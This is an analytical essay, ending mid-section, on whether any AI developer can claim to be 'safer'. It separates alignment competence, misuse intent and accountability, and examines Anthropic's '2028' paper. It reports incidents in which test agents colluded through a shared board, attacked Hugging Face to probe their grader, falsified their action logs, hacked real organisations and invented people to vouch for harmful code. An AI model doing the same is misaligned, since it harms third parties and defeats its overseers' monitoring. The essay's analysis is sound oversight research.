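# What "a safer AI developer" means: preventing misalignment, intended use and political accountability

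## Three claims inside "we are the safer developer"

An AI developer is an organisation that trains and runs AI models. A handful, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable models, and companies, governments and commentators argue over which of them should lead. One common answer, the safer-hands argument, is that a particular developer, or a particular country's developers, should lead because AI is safer under their control.

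Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American versions of the argument to 2017, when China's State Council announced its goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. The investor Marc Andreessen has called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win the "AI War". Companies also use the argument against each other. Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his colleagues left OpenAI because they did not feel its leaders were taking the issues seriously. He described the years since as almost a side-by-side experiment in two ways of doing things.

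All these speakers say that some hands are better than others. They differ on what makes them better.

### The argument in premises

People seldom spell the argument out. With A for the favoured developer or country and B for its rival, it runs roughly like this:

1. Very capable AI is coming soon, and it could do enormous harm if it is not safe.
2. Whoever leads in AI will largely decide how safe AI is for everyone.
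3. A is safer than B.
4. A can take or keep the lead without making AI less safe in the process.

Conclusion: A should lead, and governments should help A or hold B back.

The argument works only if "safe" means the same thing in every line, and usually it does not. In the premise about enormous harm, the word tends to mean that AI stays under human control and does not help terrorists. In the premise about leadership, it is more about rules and which government writes them. In the comparison of A with B, "safer" tends to mean "less authoritarian" if B is China and "more careful about testing" if B is another American company.

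The premise about harm and the comparison between A and B support the conclusion only if they concern the same harm. If the feared harm is an AI system that its makers cannot control, A must be better than B at keeping control, and it is irrelevant that B's government jails its critics. If the feared harm is a government that uses AI to crush opposition, the comparison must be about what the two governments want. The skill of A's engineers then doesn't show that A is safer, and it may even add to the danger, since reliable AI is a better tool for a bad ruler.

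The premise about getting ahead safely receives the least attention. A could be safer than B and still be nowhere near safe enough. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) makes a related point by asking why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, alliances and everything else. People who argue about who would use AI well are assuming that somebody will be able to use it.

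### Misalignment, accidents and misuse

Developers train modern AI models rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and training can leave a model with aims that its developer did not intend. When an AI system pursues such aims, this is called misalignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a recent case in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) launched cyberattacks on targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them.

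An accident is any harm that nobody intended, whether it comes from misalignment, plain error or poor containment. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) recounts one that did not involve misalignment, the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors.

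In misuse, the system does what its user wants and the user wants something harmful. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how researchers in 2022 took an AI system for designing non-toxic drugs and changed it to reward toxicity. Without malfunctioning, the system generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents within six hours.

Outsider misuse is harmful use that the developer did not want, by customers, criminals or foreign states. Developer misuse is harmful use by the developer or the government it serves. Hendrycks and colleagues put both under "malicious use", which groups a terrorist designing a pathogen with a state running mass surveillance. That category is too broad for judging developers, because a developer guards against the first kind of misuse but commits or enables the second. The remedies also differ. Restricting access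 to the most dangerous models, which they recommend as a defence against bioterrorism, would keep those models from terrorists but leave the developer and its government free to use them.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei similarly separates misuse by individuals and small organisations from misuse by states and other large actors, and says the large actors probably deserve substantially more worry. But his distinction is based on the size of the user, so a foreign army that steals a company's model counts as a large actor, even though the theft is outsider misuse that the company did not want and might have stopped.

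A developer that releases open weights publishes the numbers its model learned in training, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. Developers normally add safeguards (refusals, filters and account checks) to stop users from getting harmful help. Anyone who has the weights can remove these safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model. But publishing the weights also means the developer no longer has a monopoly on the model that it could abuse.

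### Three claims and three subjects

With these terms in hand, "A is safer than B" breaks into three claims:

- Alignment competence: A has shown more ability than B, and makes more effort, to prevent misalignment and accidents in its own systems.
- Misuse intent: A, or the government it serves, is less disposed than B to developer misuse.
- Political accountability: A, more than B, has a duty to explain its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Such a body is a forum, and the usual examples are courts, parliaments, the press and voters.

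The mention of effort is meant to cover negligence. A developer that knowingly releases a risky model may intend no harm, but it should not be rated competent just because the result was an "accident".

Misuse by outsiders falls under none of the three claims. People tend to count preventing it towards alignment competence because it takes skill, but it takes a different skill. A model that never helps anyone plan a poisoning could still deceive its developers.

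The heads of AI companies know the difference between losing control of AI and abusing control of it. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI named two separate risks in September 2026: humans could lose control of AI systems, and one person or company could end up with too much power.

Each claim can also be about a company, a government or a political system. That gives nine different statements.

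| | A company | A government | A political system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment competence | It tests and contains its models well | It employs people able to check developers' work | It tends to produce careful developers, whoever is in office |
| Misuse intent | It would not use its models to manipulate its customers | It would not use AI to spy on its citizens | It tends to keep people with such plans out of power |
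| Political accountability | A court can fine it and a parliament can question its directors | Voters can remove it | The law protects courts, press and elections from those in power |

Evidence for one of these statements supports another only with an extra premise. "This government represses people" supports "this company's models will serve repression" only if the government can make the company cooperate, or the company is willing. That may well be true, but it needs its own evidence, and an honest comparison requires evidence on the same question for companies in a democracy.

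### Anthropic's paper on AI leadership in 2028

In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *2028*, a detailed version of the safer-hands argument. *2028* describes one future in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and another in which Chinese developers are only a few months behind. Anthropic wants the wide lead, and it asks American policymakers to tighten controls on chip exports, stop Chinese companies from training on the harvested outputs of American models (distillation), and promote American AI abroad. The company would gain commercially from all three policies, which is a reason to read its premises closely but not to think them false.

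Four passages carry most of the weight, and they do not support the same claim.

Anthropic opens by arguing that whichever political system produces the most advanced models will influence the rules for AI everywhere, and that this responsibility belongs with elected governments. This argument is about a political system, and it supports the claim of political accountability. But an elected government may not write strict rules, or any rules at all. In September 2026 President Trump dismissed calls for his administration to help slow AI down as part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Anthropic adds that the rules will help determine whether AI is safe and whose interests it serves. This amounts to predicting that accountability will lead to competence and good use, which is plausible, but the passage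 gives no evidence for it.

Anthropic also says that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents and minorities, and hack governments and companies, and that the Chinese army already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's. These claims bear directly on a government's intent to misuse AI, and the army's purchases help connect that government to the country's developers. But none of this shows that Chinese engineers are worse at keeping control of AI. If anything, Anthropic assumes that they are good at it. It fears that powerful AI will free a regime from its dependence on human enforcers, and a regime can replace its police only with machines that follow orders.

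Many people would take "AI safety" to mean alignment competence, but the paper offers little evidence on it beyond a count in the passage on safety practices. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The count is some evidence of effort, but a developer can test thoroughly without publishing the results, which would be a failing of openness more than of competence. Anthropic gives no matching count for American developers. The rest of the passage concerns misuse by outsiders: Chinese models comply with malicious requests more often than American ones do, and Chinese developers often release open weights, from which anyone can remove the safeguards. (Elsewhere in the paper, Anthropic notes that Chinese developers now seem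 to be keeping their best models to themselves, which would weaken the second point.) The passage contains no case of a Chinese model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend.

Anthropic's remaining point is that close competition weakens caution. If American and Chinese developers are level, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate. This applies equally to both sides, so it supports none of the three claims about who is safer. On its own, it favours a wide gap between the two countries, which a two-year Chinese lead would also provide. It could equally favour an agreement that both sides slow down. To argue for an American lead in particular, Anthropic needs the passages on repression and democracy. Even a wide American lead would not stop American developers from racing one another, and in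 the future Anthropic prefers, a small number of them share the frontier.

The named source of the danger also shifts between "AI labs in China", the CCP and authoritarian regimes in general, and the heading of the bad scenario merges them into a "CCP-controlled AI ecosystem". Four months earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had distinguished more carefully among the actors he feared might use AI to seize or wield power. He ranked the CCP first, followed by democracies competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large datacentres, and AI companies. He found it awkward to include companies like his own, but he thought ordinary corporate governance was unlikely to be enough to govern them.

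### Three invented developers

The three claims are distinct, because a developer can be good in one way without being good in the others. Three invented developers illustrate this, each failing on exactly one count.

The first example is a careful laboratory in an autocracy. It tests every model for months on isolated machines and has never lost control of one. A congress elected only by members of the ruling party questions the directors every year and has sacked several for hiding faults. The government uses the laboratory's models to sort citizens by loyalty, and the directors are glad to help. The laboratory is competent and it answers to a forum, but its misuse intent is as bad as can be. Some readers will say that a party congress is too narrow a forum to count, but the failure would still be one of intent in a democracy where most voters wanted the same programme aimed at a minority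 and the courts allowed it.

A careless laboratory in a democracy can have good intentions and be politically accountable, yet lack alignment competence. Suppose it turns down surveillance contracts and wishes nobody harm. Reporters investigate it, parliament can summon its head, and customers can sue. But it connects new models to the internet before testing them, because testing is slow, and one day a model copies itself onto thousands of other people's computers. The laboratory loses the court case that follows, so it is held accountable, but only after the damage is done.

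Finally, a company could be skilled and well-meaning but answer to nobody. Its founder could hold all the voting shares, its home country could have no law on AI, and it could admit no inspectors and publish nothing. If it has never caused any harm, its lack of accountability may not seem like a failing, and outsiders may never be affected by it while the founder keeps his present views. But if he changes his mind or sells the company, nobody will be able to stop him or the buyer.

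These cases concern what is logically possible. Real autocracies rarely give anyone outside the leadership such power over a prized laboratory. The three qualities may usually occur together, but only evidence about actual developers can settle whether they do.

### Two earlier schemes

Researchers have drawn neighbouring distinctions before, and two of them are worth setting beside the three claims.

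When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in 2019, analysts commonly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. They attributed misuse to people with bad motives and accidents to engineers who needed more patience, competence or caution. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, which arises from the incentives that everyone involved faces. Their example is the First World War. On one well-known interpretation, Europe's interlocking railway timetables contributed to the war by forcing governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation, even though the trains worked properly and nobody misused them. The Uber crash has a structural side too, because the engineers were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

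Accidents in this scheme correspond well to alignment competence. Misuse corresponds to misuse intent, except that the scheme does not separate the developer from outsiders. Accountability appears among the remedies, not the risks. Legislatures, agencies and courts change the incentives by writing rules and assigning liability. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that no overarching authority exists to do the same between countries.

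None of the three claims corresponds to structural risk, which is where Anthropic's passage on close competition belongs. Structural risk is also a problem for the safer-hands argument as a whole, because the structural perspective assumes that in many situations changing one actor's behaviour would barely change the level of risk. Where that holds, putting A ahead of B improves safety less than a comparison of their characters suggests.

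The other scheme comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) identify three qualities that lead one party to trust another at work. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any selfish profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable. They argue that each quality can vary independently, and give the example of a mentor who is honest and brilliant but has no attachment to the junior colleague hoping for help.

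Ability corresponds to alignment competence. Because ability is specific to a domain, a company that builds the most capable models has not thereby shown that it can align them. Benevolence and integrity both bear on misuse intent. They also make clear, as the word "harmful" does not, that the judgment depends on who is making it. A government can mean well toward its own citizens and ill toward foreigners, so an American and a Kenyan could reasonably judge the same developer differently.

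Accountability does not fit at all, because Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control" it. They say people can cooperate without trust where outside controls will punish deceit. "You can hold us to account" is therefore a reason why less trust is necessary, which makes it a different kind of recommendation from "you can trust us", and a company that offers its good character in place of inspection confuses the two.

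Mayer and colleagues built their model of trust for two specific parties, primarily two individuals, so applying it to companies and states takes some care. They warned that researchers who don't say exactly who is trusting whom tend to change which parties they are discussing, and even the level of analysis, as happens when a claim about the CCP becomes a claim about a Chinese company.

### Liu Shaoshan's complaint

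Critics in China have noticed the mixing too. In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for both slower AI progress and measures to widen America's lead over China. The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, asked several experts to respond. One was Liu Shaoshan, who directs work on embodied AI (AI for robots) at a research institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei. Liu said the issue had gone beyond AI safety because Amodei was putting safety, national security, industrial competition and commercial interests into the same framework. His complaint was about the September essay, but it applies at least as well to the May paper.

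Liu's list only partly overlaps with the three claims. "Safety" covers alignment competence and probably safeguards, and "national security" largely concerns what a foreign government intends. Industrial competition and commercial interest are motives for making the argument. Liu thinks those motives are strong because once people see AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", and its political importance and valuation rise. Transformer documents similar incentives on the American side, including defence contracts that Palantir and Scale AI won while warning of China. We can't tell from these incentives whether the premises are true, since a company can profit from a correct argument.

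Liu's criticism of the framing is partly right. Safety and national security are connected, and a writer may discuss both in one essay, but evidence about one should not be used as evidence about the other. Amodei does keep some of the issues separate. His September essay lists loss of control separately from misuse, and concedes that Anthropic has had incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe. The same Global Times article also confuses different kinds of evidence when it responds to an argument about the dangers of a Chinese lead by reporting that China's open models have passed 10 billion downloads, which shows that the models are popular but does not address those dangers.

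## Preventing misalignment and accidents

The first of the three claims, alignment competence, is that a developer knows how to keep its models within their tasks, uses that knowledge even when doing so is slow or expensive, and produces models that behave as intended. Its published research, the quality of its staff and the tests it has built are evidence of what it knows. Delays, pauses, and promises kept or dropped are evidence of whether it applies that knowledge under commercial pressure. Incident rates and tests by outsiders are evidence of whether its models behave as intended.

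A developer can be strong in one part and weak in another. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows this in unusual detail.

### The attack on Hugging Face

That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two long accounts of the incident appeared on August 26. One is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and two of its staff wrote the report with a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety research group. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

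The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each one ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no internet access and no permitted way to contact other agents. On July 8 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. Because of an oversight by the test's makers, many received tasks that had no solution. Some of these agents found they could leave notes for one another in a service that the sandboxes shared. METR found that by July 13 about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on July 11.

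According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI noticed unusual activity in its own network on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

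Early reports, including Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), described models that had stolen the answers to a test they were taking. METR found a stranger motive. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of their tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got their answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR thinks they carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on the check they were worried about, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

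Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, and then joined it. A few refused and left. OpenAI had given them the aim of passing the test, but nobody had authorised the way they pursued it. Agents also picked up new goals from one another. OpenAI calls this behaviour misaligned. The sandboxes failed too, so the harm came from both misalignment and poor containment.

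### What OpenAI knew

OpenAI already had much of the knowledge it needed to stop the attack. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second AI system can read that reasoning and raise an alarm, a method called chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI had been using this method on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitor it had at the time may have done worse, because OpenAI used its investigation of the attack to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

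Simpler measures might have worked as well. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. In June, OpenAI's research on monitoring showed that the company knew how to monitor agents, but the company was not monitoring the riskiest ones.

Some of the knowledge was missing, though. Researchers have known for at least a decade about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a route its trainers did not intend. But OpenAI discovered only after the attack that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their surroundings during one of the training runs behind the main model involved, and that the training had sometimes rewarded them for it. The agents had also not learned to give up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks,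 yet those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

METR found that agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications. All the falsifications it saw were small, but a developer that monitors agents by reading transcripts has to know that the transcripts are accurate.

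Published research is limited evidence of a lead over other developers, because competitors can read it and it leaves out whatever a company keeps to itself. Staff quality is also limited evidence. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent and that more of their researchers now worry about safety, but talented people can spend all their time making models more capable. It would be more informative to know how many of them work on alignment and how much computing power they have. After the attack, OpenAI moved staff onto security, safety and alignment, so it evidently had people who could have been doing that work earlier.

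### Using the knowledge when it is costly

OpenAI had several chances to act before July 11. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios reports that on June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using the board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On July 4, the agents' activity knocked out the service that hosted the board. The security team opened an incident the next day, repaired the service, which incidentally erased the board, and let the evaluations resume.

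The published record points more to poor internal communication at OpenAI than to a decision to ignore the danger in order to ship products sooner. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. The people who had the warning apparently lacked the authority to act on it. This is still a failure of competence, since getting warnings to the right person is part of the job, but it is not clear evidence that the company put profit first.

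The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models and has none of its own to sell, made a comparable mistake the same month. It let agents use the open internet during a cyber test, and some of them acted against real people. AISI says in its *Incident Report* that it had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. So errors of this kind can happen without commercial pressure.

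Decisions that visibly set a company back are better evidence of how it responds to pressure. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) put the pause at two weeks. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its account on August 26. OpenAI also delayed Astra, its next major model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for hacking ability in its safety policy. The company had come to that conclusion only the night before.

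Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it found the first signs that its models had reached the internet. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also reports a temporary halt in training. Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the halt more narrowly, as a pause of several weeks in higher-risk training environments.

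Both companies gave something up by pausing, and they deserve some credit. But carrying on would have hurt them too, because investigators, customers and the press were watching, and another accident in August would have been far more damaging than one in May. A better test is what a developer does when only its own staff know about a problem. OpenAI failed that test on June 27. Anthropic did better on July 23, when no outsider yet knew about its breaches, although OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier had made such problems much harder to ignore.

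Anthropic has a weaker record of keeping its promises. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A promise to pause is most useful when a competitor is close behind, because the temptation to continue is greatest then, and the new policy removes the promise in that situation. A defender could reply that if Anthropic paused alone, it would hand the lead to a less careful company. This defense depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals, and a company's willingness to pause is part of the evidence of how careful it is.

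Precise promises are more useful than general ones because outsiders can later check whether the company kept them. OpenAI made some in August. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack, uses tools in training or evaluation. If another attack goes unnoticed for a week, outsiders can ask whether these rules were in force.

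### Incidents at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's July 21 disclosure of its part in the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest case was in April. In each case, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that ran the test environment, had left a connection open.

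The most serious incident involved Claude Opus 4.7, which in four runs attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems before the package registry removed it about an hour later. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it determined that the company was real.

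Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models did what they had been asked to do under a false belief about where they were. This fits the research model fairly well but Opus 4.7 less well, since in all four runs Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, then convinced itself that it was not. Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5's conduct fell short and notes that the newest model behaved best, though it warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. Calling an incident operational does not excuse the developer, because containing a model is part of alignment competence, and nobody at Anthropic had noticed the open connection for about three months.

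AISI had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the filters that normally block harmful cyber activity. AISI ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. Between July 25 and 28, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

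The institute cautions that it had misconfigured some of the tasks so that they seemed impossible without going out of bounds, and that it does not know how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. OpenAI points out that nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. That may explain part of the behaviour, but a well-aligned agent would not need a written rule against deceiving strangers.

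In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), OpenAI says Irregular found another mistaken internet connection, which OpenAI's models had used to break into a real website with the same name as a fictional company. Meta also reported that one of its models had hacked real systems during testing.

### Why incident counts cannot rank developers

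Any ranking of developers based on this record depends on what is counted. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was one incident involving about 700 agents, while Anthropic's disclosure covers three incidents and six runs. Anthropic therefore looks worse by number of incidents and much better by number of agents. AISI's 19 actions should not be counted as 19 incidents, since most of them came from a single agent's sustained effort.

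Agreeing on a unit would not be enough. The number of incidents that the public hears about depends on four things:

reported incidents = runs × true rate × share found × share disclosed

Two invented developers, Alder and Birch, show how badly the reported number can mislead.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs in a year | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| True incidents per 10,000 runs | 1 | 5 |
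| Incidents that happen | 100 | 100 |
| Share the developer finds | 80% | 10% |
| Share of those it discloses | 100% | 50% |
| Reported incidents | 80 | 5 |

Alder reports sixteen times as many incidents as Birch, although its agents cause them at one-fifth of Birch's rate. Alder still looks worse after adjusting for the number of runs, with 0.8 reported incidents per 10,000 runs compared with Birch's 0.25. To calculate the true rates, an outsider would also need to know how thoroughly each developer searched for incidents and how many it found but didn't report.

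The real record is missing most of these numbers. METR says only that OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents. Anthropic reports incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But those runs cover a wide range of cyber tests, while OpenAI's agents were all taking one very hard test that included impossible tasks. OpenAI's agents also recruited one another, so 700 agents joining an attack is not 700 independent failures. Comparing the two companies' incidents per run would therefore be meaningless.

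A developer can report zero break-ins simply because it never looked for them. Anthropic knew of none on July 22, but by July 24 its review had found three, with no change to the models. The first two victims it reached had not noticed anything, so those cases would probably have stayed hidden without the review.

Developers also have less reason to disclose if readers hold every disclosure against them, because that rewards secrecy. METR admits that while drafting and editing its report, it kept in mind that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in, though it stands by its conclusions. METR took no payment. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information, but METR says it disclosed any redactions that were important to its conclusions. These terms were good by the industry's standards, but OpenAI chose to offer them, and a more secretive company would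 not have.

Capability also distorts the count. A weak model may try to leave its sandbox and fail unnoticed, while a strong one may escape and make the news. Developers with the most capable models will tend to have the most dramatic incidents, even if their models are no more inclined to misbehave. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-weight ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

Better investigations of incidents would help. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. Searching the training data would begin to show how often such behaviour occurs when nobody is looking for it.

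### Tests under the same conditions

The other approach is to give different models the same task under the same conditions instead of relying on incidents. Several sets of figures from the summer and autumn of 2026 come from such tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports the cheating rates AISI measured, where cheating means taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve the task's goal. The rates for the 122 runs are derived from AISI's own report. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives results from a later AISI exercise, in which the targets were simulated and agents could attack software suppliers that were not part of their task. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives OpenAI's own figures.

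| What the testers measured | Tester | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to cheat in cyber tests | AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6%, Claude Mythos Preview 7.8% |
| Runs with unsanctioned action on the live internet | AISI | Claude Mythos 5 9 of 43, GPT-5.6 Sol 1 of 35 |
| Runs with a completed attack on out-of-scope simulated targets | AISI | GPT-6 Astra 29.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 6.3% |
| Going beyond the authorised target | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, GPT-6 Astra 0% |

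Neither company did better throughout the table. OpenAI's model cheated more often than Anthropic's in the first test, but Anthropic's model did much worse on the live internet. Some of the reversal may be because Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 are different models. The tests also differ, and a model that often breaks small rules is not necessarily the one most likely to deceive a stranger.

The live-internet result may be too weak to rank the two models, because the runs were not independent. AISI found that one agent left behind instructions and accounts that later agents discovered and used, so the nine bad runs may be only two or three separate failures. If the runs had been independent and the models equally prone to misbehave, chance would produce a gap at least this large in Sol's favour less than 2% of the time.

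Astra's results are the most instructive because OpenAI and AISI seem to disagree about the same pair of models. OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, but in AISI's simulation Astra completed more attacks than Sol. Both sets of measurements could be accurate. OpenAI and AISI used different tasks, and AISI had again switched off the filters that stop harmful cyber activity. AISI also counted completed attacks, which depend on skill as well as inclination. A model that tries an attack in 60% of runs and succeeds one time in ten completes far fewer attacks than one that tries in 30% and almost always succeeds, but it is less well aligned. Checking whether skill explains Astra's result would require the rates of attempted attacks. Completed attacks should still matter to anyone worried about the damage a model could do, and on that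 measure Astra is worse.

AISI's figures deserve more weight because it has neither OpenAI's nor Socket's commercial interest in the findings. OpenAI benefits if its new model looks better than the old one. Socket, which criticises OpenAI for leaving the outside findings out of its launch announcement, sells protection against attacks on software suppliers. But AISI's figures describe particular models, and a developer's next model can be quite different. A ranking of OpenAI made in July from Sol's results would have needed redoing in September.

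### Evidence on Chinese developers

All the rates so far are for American models, so they can't be used to compare the United States with China. Anthropic bases that comparison on its count of Chinese laboratories that published safety evaluation results, 3 out of 13. It says the growing concern about safety among Chinese researchers has not produced practices "on par with labs in the US".

The count covers 2025, so it excludes models that Chinese developers have released since, such as Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. The missing American count would also be hard to produce, because someone would have to choose which developers to include. A list of the top 13 American developers would include many companies with much smaller safety teams than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and some of those companies might publish nothing. If the list included only those three leaders, the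 fair comparison would be with the three leading Chinese developers. American developers may well lead in publication under either method, but the figure of 3 out of 13 does not establish that they do.

Publishing safety research is also weak evidence of safe results. When Anthropic made its comparison on May 14, one of its models had already broken into a real organisation during a test, and the company did not know. Anthropic publishes a great deal about safety, and its publications in May were good evidence of knowledge and effort, but they contained no sign of this containment failure.

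Chinese developers have had similar incidents. The technical paper on ROME, an agent model built by a team at Alibaba, describes how the model, during training, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to do either. The team deserves the same credit as the American developers for reporting this. The paper doesn't show how often such incidents happen at Alibaba, or in China as a whole. If Chinese developers have fewer reported incidents than American ones, that could mean better alignment, less capable agents, less searching for incidents or less disclosure.

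Open weights make part of the comparison easier because outsiders can test many Chinese models as often as they like, without the developer's permission. By contrast, OpenAI had never intended to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack. But open weights show only how the finished model behaves, not whether the developer monitored its training or what its staff did when an alarm went off.

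Chatham House, a London think tank, goes further and argues that knowing where a model was built, or by whom, is little help in deciding how to govern it. It notes that the Hugging Face attack came from an American company's model running on American chips, and that every model AISI had tested cheated at least some of the time. These are good reasons to doubt that keeping Chinese models out will prevent accidents, but they don't show that all developers are equally competent. In AISI's tests, Sol attempted to cheat about 1.6 times as often as Mythos Preview, and a difference of that size between countries would be worth knowing about.

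In one test of deception, GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, reportedly deceived in 14.5% of cases, compared with 46.77% and 58.65% for two open-weight models from OpenAI. If all three models faced the same prompts and the same definition of deception, this is evidence against the assumption that American models are always more honest. Even then, it is not a like-for-like comparison of the two companies, because OpenAI keeps its most capable models closed and may put more alignment work into them. A different test could also reverse the ranking, as happened between OpenAI and Anthropic.

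## Stopping outsiders from misusing a model

The figures people quote most often for a safety gap between American and Chinese models measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, such as for help with a cyberattack. They don't measure deception or escapes. Testers often add a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. In *2028*, Anthropic relies on figures of this kind, which are the only model test results in its passage on safety practices.

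Refusal rates measure safeguards against misuse by outsiders. They should matter to anyone worried about terrorists or criminals, but they do not directly measure any of the three claims.

### Refusal is not alignment

A model can refuse every harmful request from the public and still be misaligned. For example, it might refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent but hack the computer that scores its tests. A model that obeyed everyone perfectly would be dangerous because of the people giving it orders. It would fail every refusal test, even though its developer might have no trouble controlling it.

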